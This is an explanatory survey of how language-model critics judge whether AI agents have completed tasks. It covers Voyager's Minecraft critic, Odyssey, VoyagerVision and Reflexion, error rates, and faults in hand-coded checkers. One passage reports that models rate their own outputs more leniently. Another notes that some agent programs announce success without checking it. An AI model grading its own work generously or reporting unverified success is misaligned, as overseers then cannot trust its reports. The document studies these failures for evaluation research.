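# Language models as judges of task completion: how well they replace hand-coded success checkers, and what they cost

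## How an agent's work is checked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by writing programs, calling tools or operating software such as a web browser or a phone. The model chooses an action, the software executes it and returns an observation (a screenshot, a file listing, an error message), and the cycle repeats until the agent stops. The trajectory is the record of one attempt, including all its observations, actions and messages. The end state is the condition of the files, database, game or device when the attempt ends.

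An agent can stop without having done what the user asked, so its result has to be checked against the request. While the agent is still working, the check determines whether it should stop or try again. Researchers also count successes to compare agents, and developers who train agents keep the successful trajectories as examples. In the older method, a person writes a program to check the result. A newer method uses a critic, which is a call to a language model that judges whether the agent completed the task. Papers also call the critic a judge, verifier, evaluator or auditor.

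### Three ways to check a saved note

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 116 tasks across 20 Android apps. One task is to create a note in the app Markor with a given file name and text.

A hand-coded checker tests the device's state directly. Markor stores its notes as files, so the benchmark checks a note with a single call, `file_exists(file_name, content=text)`. The call reads the device's storage through a developer tool that gives access to files, app databases and system settings. Although the call is short, it depends on a good deal of preparation. Someone has to know where the app stores its data, and each task also needs code that puts the device into a known state beforehand and cleans up afterwards. Without that code, a note left over from an earlier attempt would pass the test. The check is exact but covers only what it was written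 to test, so this call would not detect that the agent had deleted a different note along the way.

Self-reflection needs no task-specific code. M3A, the agent that Rawles and colleagues built to try out their benchmark, looks at the screen before and after each action and writes a short summary of what the action was meant to do, whether it worked, why it may have failed and what to do next. M3A adds this summary to the history it uses to choose its next action. The summary need not include a verdict on whether the note now exists. With GPT-4 Turbo, M3A completed 30.6% of the tasks, against 19.8% for a simpler version that lacked both the reflection and the operating guidelines, so the difference can't be attributed to reflection alone.

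The third method gives a critic the task description and either the whole trajectory or only the final screen as evidence. *OS-Themis* (2026) presents a critic for agents that operate graphical interfaces. In one example, which closely resembles the Markor task, the agent must add "Hello, world!" at the top of an existing note. The critic doesn't need to be told where Markor stores its files. It first picks out the important steps that a screenshot can confirm: the app opens, the right file opens, the cursor is at the very beginning, and the exact string appears above the original text.

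A critic that works from screenshots can judge only what appears on the screen. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) describes an agent that correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB. The screenshot did not show the file size, so the critic had no evidence either way. A hand-coded checker could have read the size from the disk. But this was one of 53 errors the team examined. Faulty reasoning caused 19 of them and misread screenshots caused 16, so the critic mostly misjudged evidence it did have.

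A judge that reads the full trajectory can also find evidence that the agent overlooked. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, but the agents acted on it in only 7. No human has yet checked the annotations for agreement, so the exact figures are provisional.

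### Tasks that nobody wrote down in advance

For a fixed benchmark, writing checkers by hand is manageable because much of the code can be reused. The file test above also works for file managers and media players, and filling one task template with random names and texts produces many different tasks. But a person still has to write each template.

Checks are harder to code by hand when a program invents the tasks. *OpenMobile* (2026) generates tasks for training phone agents. Its tasks for Markor include inserting "IMPORTANT:" in bold at the start of an existing note, and writing "Draft version" and then using search-and-replace to change "Draft" to "Final". A check for the first must account for how the app marks bold type. For the second, a file containing "Final version" would not show whether the agent used search-and-replace or typed the words. A third task asks how many visible notes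 in another app have "Plan" or "Planning" in their titles, which leaves no file to inspect. A programmer would have to study every new task and write its test before the agent could move on. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for using a critic in Minecraft, where the system proposes its own next task.

A language model can also write the missing checker, so a programmer doesn't have to. But the model may misread the task when writing the checker, just as it may when judging the result.

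### Verdict and critique

A critic can return a yes-or-no verdict and a critique that explains the verdict and proposes a fix. For the note, the verdict might be "no" and the critique "the file exists but is empty; open it and type the text". Software uses the verdict to end the run, start another attempt or add one to the count of successes. The critique goes into the agent's instructions for the next attempt, so a benchmark that only ranks agents doesn't need it.

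The `file_exists` test gives only a verdict. It returns "false" whether the note is absent, misnamed or missing a comma. Self-reflection often produces an explanation and a proposed fix but no clear verdict.

Verdicts and critiques also need different measurements. A verdict can be compared with a reference label, but a critique has to be judged by whether the next attempt goes better. Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee that it will. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, and an agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of them. Agents responded in 34, usually by replanning or retrying, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan. However, the sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any that a good critique rescued.

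### How far the critic stands from the agent

Critics vary in how separate they are from the agent whose work they judge. In the least separate setup, the developer asks the agent in the same conversation whether it has finished, with all its earlier reasoning still in view. A critic can also be a fresh call to the same model, which receives only the task and the evidence. A critic that uses a different model is more separate still, because it has also been trained differently. Self-verification means using a critic built on the agent's own model, usually as a fresh call with its own prompt.

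A model may be lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. It is less clear whether reviewing in a fresh session removes this bias. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review in the same session, in a fresh session and by a different model, on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors found. Review in the same session scored 27.1% and review in a fresh session 28.6%, a difference well within chance. The different model, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%, which was not significantly better than the fresh session either.

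An earlier report, Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), first claimed that review in a fresh session was clearly better than a single review in the same session. The revised version, which counts all the usable runs, no longer finds that advantage, but it still finds that a fresh session works better than a second review in the same session. The study is small, and the raw outputs of the same-model reviews no longer exist, so it cannot rule out a modest advantage over a single review.

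*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. It measured how much accuracy a model would gain if it kept producing answers until the critic accepted one. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger with a critic from the same model family, and largest with one from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. One possible explanation is that recent reasoning models already check their work as they go, so checking it again adds little. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their outputs.

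These were mostly mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, where the critic could see only the problem and the proposed answer. An agent's work leaves evidence that a critic can inspect, such as a saved file. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a critic built on the same model as the agent can still catch errors because it concentrates on one claim at a time and can look up a source or do a calculation that the agent skipped. For the note, having a fresh call to the same model open the file is probably a better check than having a different model read only the agent's closing message.

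### Measuring a critic's errors

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at various tasks and 40 of them succeed. A critic judges every attempt without knowing the true outcome.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Attempt failed | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The base rate, *p*, is the share of attempts that succeed before any checking, here 40%. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of successful attempts that the critic rejects, here 12 of 40, or 30%. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of failed attempts that it accepts, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Most papers call *f* the false positive rate and *r* the false negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, here 28 of 34, or 82%.

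Precision follows from the other three quantities. Successful attempts that the critic accepts make up *p*(1 − *r*) of the total, and failed attempts that it accepts make up (1 − *p*)*f*. Therefore:

precision = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If the same critic judges harder tasks, on which only 10 attempts in 100 succeed, it accepts 7 of the 10 successes and, at the same 10% false acceptance rate, 9 of the 90 failures. Its precision falls to 7 out of 16, or 44%, so more than half of the work it approves is wrong. Returning to 82% precision would require a false acceptance rate of about 1.7%.

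Overall accuracy does not show this. The critic judges 82 attempts correctly in the first case and 88 in the second, because rejecting is usually correct when nearly everything fails. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.47 between the two cases. Some critics give a score instead of a yes or no. Studies commonly evaluate these with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing.

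A false rejection wastes an attempt that had already worked, while a false acceptance ends the work with the task undone. Each retry gives the critic another chance to accept a failed attempt.

The example holds *r* and *f* fixed, but they vary in real critics. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) analysed 15 automatic evaluators on 1,106 web-agent runs labelled by experts. One critic based on GPT-4o passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. In the table above, raising *f* across that range would by itself lower precision from 91% to 72%. All 15 evaluators judged the strongest agent's failures more leniently than other agents' failures on the same tasks.

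Evaluators based on language models may pass a smaller share of failures on harder tasks. On tasks that no other agent solved, they passed 12.4% of failures on average, against 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent solved. This would reduce the fall in precision on hard tasks, but Li found the opposite pattern in another domain, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

### Errors in the reference labels

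All of these measures assume that somebody knows which attempts succeeded, but human experts do not always agree on that. Li found that where two experts had labelled the same web run, they agreed in 89.3% of cases (kappa 0.78).

Hand-coded checkers also make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the attempts, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. The other 4.7% were broken tasks, such as a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that reported no battery. The error rate varied considerably between benchmarks, and the study found no wrong verdicts among 24 from a benchmark that checks records in business software. The study covered only recorded failures, so it does not show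 how often the same checkers pass incomplete work.

Other audits have also found checkers that pass incomplete work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes customer-service tasks in which an agent that does nothing passes, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), Song, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to search for faults in the checkers of three robot simulations. They found 61 faults across 142 tasks, and 40 of the faults let incomplete work through. One checker credited a robot with placing a computer mouse on a stand while the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm above it, because the code tested whether the gripper had received the command to open. Repairing the checkers changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a given robot policy.

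Such errors distort measurements of a critic's accuracy. Suppose 10.7% of recorded failures are really successes, as in the sample that Dong and colleagues examined, and a critic accepts 70% of real successes and no real failures. A researcher who trusted the labels would count the mislabelled successes it accepted as false acceptances, and would report a false acceptance rate of about 7.5% instead of zero.

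## Voyager: a second GPT-4 decides whether a Minecraft program worked

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up blocks and turn them into tools. The game sets no final goal, but its tools form a sequence because a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. Voyager, the agent that Wang and colleagues built in 2023, plays by writing programs. It receives a text description of its surroundings and inventory, since it can't see the screen, and controls its character through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library with functions for moving, crafting and fighting. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes the tasks and writes the programs, and a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the programs worked.

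### From a proposed task to a stored program

Each cycle starts with the automatic curriculum, a GPT-4 call that proposes the next task. The prompt includes an instruction to propose tasks that lead to as many diverse discoveries as possible, the agent's state, and the tasks the agent has completed and failed. The proposal is a short phrase in a fixed format, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]" or "Craft [quantity] [item]".

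Another GPT-4 call writes a program for the task. Its prompt includes the five most relevant programs from the skill library, where Voyager stores programs that worked before. Running the new program in the game produces progress messages in the chat log, any error messages from the code interpreter, and a new state, which includes what the character now carries, wears and stands near.

The critic receives the task and this new state. It writes out its reasoning, then sets `success` to true or false, and adds a critique if the task failed. After a failure, a new round begins, and the code-writing call receives the critique, the old program, the chat log and the errors. After four failed rounds, Voyager records the task as failed and gets another from the curriculum, which can propose the failed task again later.

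The critic's verdict affects later tasks as well as the current one. If the critic judges that the program worked, Voyager stores it in the skill library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of the code. Voyager turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can find the program when a similar task comes up. Voyager also adds the task to the list of completed tasks, which the curriculum uses to choose what to try next.

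### What evidence the critic receives

Wang and colleagues publish the critic's full prompt, which describes the type of landscape, the time, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and the contents of known chests. They left out nearby creatures and previously seen blocks, which the curriculum receives, because they considered these useless for judging completion. The critic also doesn't receive the program, the chat log, the error messages or the inventory from before the attempt.

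Because the critic reads only the state and not the chat log, it can't take a program's own success message as proof. Some programs send such a message without testing for success. One stored program ends with "Filled the bucket with water." but never checks whether the bucket is full.

Withholding the earlier inventory is riskier, because the critic can't tell what the agent just collected from what it already had. The agent keeps its inventory from task to task, even if its character dies. If it already holds five pieces of raw iron and the task is to mine five, a program that does nothing would satisfy the prompt's rules. Wang and colleagues report no such case, but they did not look for false acceptances.

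Under those rules, exceeding the requirement counts as success, and mining and smelting tasks are judged by the inventory alone. The prompt also contains seven worked examples, five of successes and two of failures. In one, the task is to mine three wood logs, and the inventory holds two oak and two spruce logs. The correct verdict is success because both kinds are wood logs, making four in total.

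In another example, the task is to mine five `iron_ore`, and the inventory holds five `raw_iron`. The correct verdict is again success, because mining iron ore in Minecraft yields raw iron. A program that only looked for `iron_ore` in the inventory would get this wrong. GPT-4 may have known the answer anyway, but a person supplied it in the example, much as a programmer would add an exception to a hand-coded checker.

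The example for eating is weaker. The critic should conclude that the agent ate the food if the hunger bar is at its maximum of 20, but the bar could also be full because the agent was never hungry. And if the agent ate one item and its hunger bar is still at 15, it has completed the task, but the critic has little evidence of it.

Wang and colleagues also adapted the other prompts to what the critic can check. They instruct the curriculum to avoid tasks that can't be verified from the player's status, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a certain size, and they exclude all placing, building, planting and trading. In the code-writing prompt, they add a reminder that the completeness check uses the final inventory. Voyager's results therefore come from tasks that its designers selected partly because they are easy to verify.

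### A wooden pickaxe in two rounds

One of the failures in the critic's prompt is an attempt to craft a wooden pickaxe. Suppose the curriculum has proposed "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe", and GPT-4's first program makes planks and sticks but never places the crafting table on the ground. The crafting function requires a placed table, so the program stops with an error, leaving one crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks in the inventory.

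The critic doesn't receive the error, but it does receive the inventory, which contains no pickaxe. In the prompt's example, the reasoning is that the agent has enough materials but didn't craft the pickaxe. `success` is false, and the critique advises crafting the pickaxe at a crafting table from three spruce planks and two sticks.

For the second round, GPT-4 receives the interpreter's error, which shows where the program stopped, and the critique, which gives the recipe. Its instructions are to explain what went wrong, write a plan and only then write code. The new program places the table and crafts the pickaxe. The inventory now contains the pickaxe, three planks, two sticks and the table, which the character picks up after each program. The critic returns true with an empty critique, and Voyager stores the program.

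A hand-coded checker could have given both verdicts by testing whether the inventory contains at least one `wooden_pickaxe`, but it would not have supplied the recipe.

### Results with and without the critic

Voyager collected an average of 63 different items in three runs (63, 58 and 67), each with 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of writing and running a program. The score counts items the character obtained, so a lenient critic could not inflate it directly. The average was 3.3 times that of the best competing system, though Wang and colleagues give the ratio as 3.1 in the 2024 journal version.

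Without self-verification, Voyager found 73% fewer items, which would reduce its average of 63 to about 17. Removing self-verification lowered the count more than removing the chat log or the error messages did, and Wang and colleagues call it the most important type of feedback. Replacing the automatic curriculum with randomly chosen items lowered the count even further, by 93%.

The 73% figure depends on what replaced the critic, and according to the paper's appendix, nothing did. The reduced version wrote a program for each task and revised it three times before moving on, even if an earlier draft had worked. That took four rounds per task, so it could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 rounds. The full system moves on as soon as the critic accepts a program, so it could attempt up to 160 tasks if every first program worked. Its early tasks seem to have gone quickly, since it had its first wooden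 tool after six rounds on average.

The missing signal to stop could thus explain much of the loss, even if the critiques contributed nothing. The reduced version also had no verdict for deciding which programs to add to the skill library, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether it stored its unverified programs. The experiment shows that some check on success matters a great deal in this system, but not how much of the benefit comes from the verdict and how much from the critique.

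The result also doesn't show that the check has to be a language model, because Wang and colleagues did not try a hand-coded checker. The curriculum's fixed format weakens their argument that someone would have to write one for every new task. For tasks such as "Mine 5 iron_ore" or "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe", one general function could read the quantity and item from the phrase and count that item in the inventory. It would need a table of exceptions for cases such as raw iron and the different kinds of wood, and separate checks for killing and eating. It might have recovered most of the 73% loss, or it might have failed on too many unusual tasks.

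Wang and colleagues also did not test a cheaper critic. GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 at the time, and they used GPT-3.5 where they thought it sufficient, for background questions and for describing programs. They also compared the two models at writing the code, and GPT-4 obtained 5.7 times as many items. GPT-4 remained the critic throughout that test, so the results do not show how well GPT-3.5 would have judged.

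### Self-verification against self-reflection

Wang and colleagues describe self-verification as "more comprehensive than self-reflection" because it both checks success and reflects on mistakes. This is a fair description of the output, since the critic must return true or false, which self-reflection doesn't require. Experiments would have to show whether self-verification also makes a better agent, and the comparison with other systems doesn't show this.

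The Voyager paper adapts three other methods to Minecraft and compares Voyager with them. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions. Reflexion adds written self-reflection to ReAct. AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. All three received the same overall goal, "explore the world and get as many items as possible".

| System | Uses Voyager's critic | Source of its tasks | Items collected in each run |
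|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | no | the overall goal | 4, 4, 2 |
| Reflexion | yes | the overall goal | 5, 5, 5 |
| AutoGPT | no | subgoals from GPT-4 | 11, 22, 25 |
| Voyager | yes | automatic curriculum | 63, 58, 67 |

The Reflexion baseline combined reflection with Voyager's own self-verification module but collected only five items per run. Its poor result is therefore not evidence against reflection without verification. AutoGPT had no critic and treated a subgoal as complete whenever the program ran without an error, yet it collected almost four times as many items as Reflexion.

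The source of the tasks probably explains more of this pattern than the critic does. The critic in the Reflexion baseline had no definite condition to test, because the goal of getting as many items as possible has no end point. Voyager's critic judges specific tasks such as "Mine 3 wood logs". A critic may be useful only when another part of the system supplies goals that an agent can visibly reach.

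The version of Voyager without a critic comes closer to a fair test. The code-writing prompt asks GPT-4 to explain why the last program failed, and the description of the ablation mentions no change to this step. GPT-4 therefore probably still wrote explanations of its mistakes in that version, which found 73% fewer items. This supports the view that reflection without a verdict is not enough. But the prompt may also have made the results worse, since asking why a program failed can lead GPT-4 to change one that already works. To isolate the effect of the critique, Wang and colleagues would have had to run Voyager with the verdict alone.

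### Judging whether a creature is dead

The paper doesn't report how often the critic wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects an attempt. Wang and colleagues say only that it occasionally fails, for instance by "not recognizing spider string as a success signal of beating a spider". Spiders in Minecraft drop string when they die, so in this case the critic wrongly rejected an attempt in which the agent had killed the spider.

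The prompt helps to explain the error. The critic gets no list of nearby creatures and no record of the fight, so it has to infer a kill from what the agent picked up. One worked example treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie, but no example covers spiders. The zombie rule is also unreliable, because a dead zombie sometimes drops nothing and rotten flesh from an earlier fight stays in the inventory.

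Kill tasks also caused trouble for generated checkers. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a language model writes small programs that test for success in Craftax-Classic, a simplified game modelled on Minecraft. The researchers wrote a correct test for each skill and compared it with the generated one over at least 150 episodes. The two disagreed only on skills that involve killing creatures. The generated tests counted a creature as killed once it had disappeared, but the game also removes creatures that are out of the agent's view. These errors were false acceptances, whereas the spider error was a false rejection. Both checks relied on an indirect sign of the kill instead of a record of it. A similar comparison with correct tests would have measured the error rate of Voyager's critic.

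### What a false acceptance leaves behind

A false rejection wastes at most the remaining rounds on one task, and the curriculum can propose that task again. A false acceptance puts a faulty program into the skill library. GPT-3.5 then describes what the program appears to do, based on its code, and the description doesn't mark the program as faulty. The curriculum records the task as completed and has instructions to repeat tasks only when necessary. The published algorithm adds and retrieves programs but has no step that retests or deletes them.

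Stored programs also call one another. Wang and colleagues print a program for mining cobblestone that calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` when the character has no pickaxe. If the stored pickaxe program is faulty, the cobblestone program can fail even though its own code is sound. If Voyager's critic had the 82% precision of the critic in the earlier table, 18% of the stored programs would be faulty. For a new program that depends on three stored ones, the chance that all three work would be only about 55%, if faults are independent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the precision of Voyager's critic.

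A faulty program can enter Voyager's library even when the critic's verdict is correct, because the critic judges one attempt and Voyager stores the code for use in other situations. One of the five library programs that Wang and colleagues print, which makes wooden planks, has such a fault. It checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none, but it doesn't then update the variable that records the type of log. It then tries to craft planks of an undefined type, which should cause an error. The program works whenever the character already carries a log, so the critic could rightly accept an attempt that began with one. The fault is also hard to notice, because the failed run leaves a log in the inventory and the next run should succeed.

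The code-writing call can sometimes work around such faults, since it receives error messages and can write its own version of a step. The library as a whole was clearly useful. Wang and colleagues placed Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking an average of 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. The working programs therefore outweighed any bad ones, but the test doesn't show how many bad ones there were.

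Later studies of other agents measured the harm from bad entries more directly. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examined AgentDriver, a driving agent that retrieves its own past runs as examples. The researchers compared several ways of adding runs to memory with versions that stored the correct trajectory instead of the agent's own. Each ordinary version immediately performed worse than its corrected counterpart. When the researchers put errors into the initial memory, performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though they added nothing further.

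In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) constructed useful and wrong skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The agent succeeded on 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with useful skills and 20% with wrong ones. It completed only one fewer task with wrong skills than with none, so the clearer loss was the missed benefit of correct skills.

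They also describe how an error can outlast the entry that introduced it. An agent follows a faulty rule, the record of that run contains the resulting mistake, and the agent later derives a new rule from the record. Deleting the original rule leaves the record and the new rule in place. Their evidence for the full cycle is only correlational. As a remedy, they keep the records of past runs but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. This did better than stored guidance in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, though part of the gain may come from guidance that fits the task more closely.

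Finding the faulty entry is also difficult. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a study of skills for software work, points out that a failed run with a skill doesn't prove that the skill was at fault. The agent may lack the ability, the checker may be too narrow, or the run may have failed by chance. The same ambiguity arises in Voyager when a new program fails because of an old one, and the critic has even less evidence because it never sees the code.

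### Odyssey: a critic with rules for each type of task

In *ODYSSEY*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a Minecraft agent that uses Voyager's environment and runs on open models, some with only 8 billion parameters. They didn't run Voyager with GPT-4 for comparison because they estimated that each experiment would cost thousands of dollars. Their agent chooses from a library of 40 basic and 183 composite skills instead of writing its own programs, so a false acceptance can't add a faulty program to the library, but it can still make the agent move on too early.

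Their critic receives three things that Voyager's did not: the inventory from before the task, the chat log and a list of nearby creatures. Its prompt also contains rules for particular types of task:

- For a crafting task, the critic checks whether the item is in the inventory or among the equipment, and ignores the other materials.
- For a mining task, it checks whether the item is in the inventory or has increased since before the task.
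- For hoeing and planting, it checks whether farmland or the seed appears among the nearby blocks.
- The chat log may count as evidence of failure but never of success.

The last rule uses the log without accepting a program's own success message as proof. The mining rule does not make full use of the new evidence. It is met if the item is in the inventory or its quantity has increased, so an agent that already had the item passes without mining anything. Requiring an increase would have prevented this.

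Most of these rules would fit in a few lines of ordinary code, and a program could read the task type and item from Odyssey's regular skill names, such as `mineDiamond` and `craftIronPickaxe`. To judge success, the language model is largely carrying out a hand-coded check written in English. It still has to match names, and it writes the critique that the agent uses when choosing another skill. But a small model may apply the rules wrongly, which code would not do. Liu and colleagues report no error rate for the critic, and they ablate the planner and the skill library but not the critic.

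### VoyagerVision: a critic that gets a screenshot

Voyager's text description of the world contains little information about shape, so its curriculum avoids building. In a demonstration, Wang and colleagues had a person look at what the agent had built and write the critique in place of GPT-4, and the agent then revised its program. With this feedback, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a frame of blocks that leads to another part of the game, but Wang and colleagues did not report a success rate.

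*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) gave this work to GPT-4o, a model that accepts images. After each program, the system takes a screenshot from the character's point of view, and the critic's prompt makes it the main evidence for building tasks. Smyth and Suglia replaced the examples about collecting resources with examples about a wooden pole, and removed the ban on building from the curriculum. They also had the curriculum ask for total quantities, so that the critic doesn't need to know the earlier inventory. If the agent has 4 logs and needs 11, the task should ask for 11, because the logs it already carries will count.

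In a test, the system tried to build each of five structures ten times, with half the attempts in flat worlds and half in ordinary terrain. The researchers checked the results by hand, which provides error figures missing from the original paper.

| Structure | Successes according to the critic | Successes according to the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wall | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
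| Stairs | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Portal | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pyramid | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

The critic's overall precision was 90%, and it accepted 2 of the 32 failed builds, or about 6%. Both were pyramids, which have three tiers, each centred on the one below. The critic accepted four pyramids in all, so half were wrong, but four are too few to establish a rate. A single view from the ground may not show whether each tier has the right size and position. The totals would also not show a false rejection if a false acceptance of the same structure offset it. Since the system can retry a build after a rejection, the 6% is a rate per build, not per verdict.

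The screenshot also creates a new way to fail, because the critic must reject even a perfect pole if it is outside the picture. In one of the prompt's examples, no pole is visible, and the correct verdict is failure because the agent either didn't build it or didn't stand where it could be seen. Smyth and Suglia instruct the code-writing model to move the character to a good position after building, but found that it sometimes chose a poor one.

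Smyth and Suglia did not show the critic the same builds with and without the screenshot, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the new prompts. In 12 open-ended runs of 50 iterations each, the agent built an average of 2.75 different structures per run. The critic gets the screenshot only after the whole program has run. Smyth and Suglia suggest taking screenshots during construction, which might let the critic catch a misplaced bottom tier before the agent builds on top of it.

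## Reflexion and after: retrying on the model's own verdict

Voyager's critic produces its verdict and its critique in one call. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which Voyager's designers adapted as a baseline, uses a separate component for each. Its agents write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and then try again.

A language model, called the actor, attempts the task. An evaluator then scores the trajectory, in most of the experiments as pass or fail. After a fail, another language model call receives the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short reflection on the mistake and what to do instead. The actor starts again with the new reflection in its prompt. This repeats until the evaluator passes an attempt or the attempts run out. The system keeps only the last one to three reflections so that the prompt doesn't grow too long, and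 the model's weights never change.

In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. The second attempt succeeded in three actions.

The evaluator decides whether an attempt failed before the reflection call begins. If it rejects a good attempt, the model has to explain a mistake the agent never made. If it accepts a bad attempt, the loop ends without a reflection. The results therefore depend on how good the verdicts were, which came from a different source in each experiment.

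### Where Reflexion's verdicts came from

| Tasks | Source of the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: 134 household tasks played in text | the game's signal that the task is complete, and a hand-written rule for giving up | 130 solved within 12 trials, 22 points more than without reflection |
| HotPotQA: 100 questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | comparison with the correct answer | GPT-4 with web search rose from 39% to 51% |
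| HumanEval: short Python programs | tests that the model wrote itself | GPT-4 rose from 80% to 91% |
| MBPP: short Python programs | tests that the model wrote itself | GPT-4 fell from 80% to 77% |

ALFWorld signals when the agent has completed a task but not when it has failed. Shinn and colleagues tried using a language model to detect failure, but the figure of 130 tasks comes from their hand-written rule. The rule triggers a reflection when the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same response, or when an attempt exceeds 30 actions. It detects that the agent is stuck without checking anything about the goal, so the result isn't evidence about language models as critics.

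It is good evidence that the reflections help, though. The comparison agent also restarted whenever the rule fired, but it wrote no reflections and stopped improving after six or seven trials. Both agents had the same opportunities to retry, so the reflections probably account for most of the difference.

In the HotPotQA experiment, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. The agent never saw the correct answer, but the check kept it from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Reflections helped here too, as a version that received the record of its last attempt without a reflection ended 8 points below the full method.

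Reflexion did not help everywhere. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections were not useful. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

### Programs that passed their own tests

For each programming problem, the model wrote its own unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with expected values. The system discarded tests with invalid syntax and kept up to six. If a program passed them all, the system submitted it. Otherwise the model wrote a reflection and tried again. These model-written tests can pass an incorrect program or fail a correct one.

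| Problems | First draft correct | With Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed the tests | Correct programs among those that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

More exactly, 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, both in Python. Shinn and colleagues call these false positive rates, but they are shares of the accepted programs, which makes them one minus the precision. The false acceptance rate has to be calculated from the rest of the table.

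If the figures describe first drafts, about 85 of every 100 MBPP programs passed their tests, and about 14 of those were wrong. Since 20 of the 100 were wrong, about two thirds of the wrong programs passed. The same calculation for HumanEval gives about one in 20. If the figures describe the final programs, the rates are about a half for MBPP and an eighth for HumanEval. These estimates are rough because the inputs are rounded, but on either reading wrong programs were far more likely to pass the tests on MBPP than on HumanEval.

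This largely explains why Reflexion failed on MBPP in Python. If later drafts are no better than first drafts, an agent that retries until its tests pass can't have an accuracy higher than the precision of those tests. That precision was 99% on HumanEval but 84% on MBPP, only 4 points above the accuracy of the first drafts. In addition, 59% of the programs that failed the MBPP tests were correct, so the model went back to change working code.

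On MBPP in Rust, the share of accepted programs that were wrong was also 16%, but Reflexion gained 4 points. Only 71% of the first drafts were correct, which left more room for improvement with tests of the same quality.

Another experiment separates the verdict from the reflection. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 30. It solved 26 with reflection but no tests, 30 with tests but no reflection, and 34 with both. Without tests, the model couldn't stop when a program was right and went on to make harmful edits, much like the version of Voyager without a critic. When it had tests but no reflection, the tests found errors but the corrections often didn't address them. Both parts seem to have been necessary, but each result is within four problems of GPT-4 alone, so chance could account for the differences.

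### The same method without the answer key

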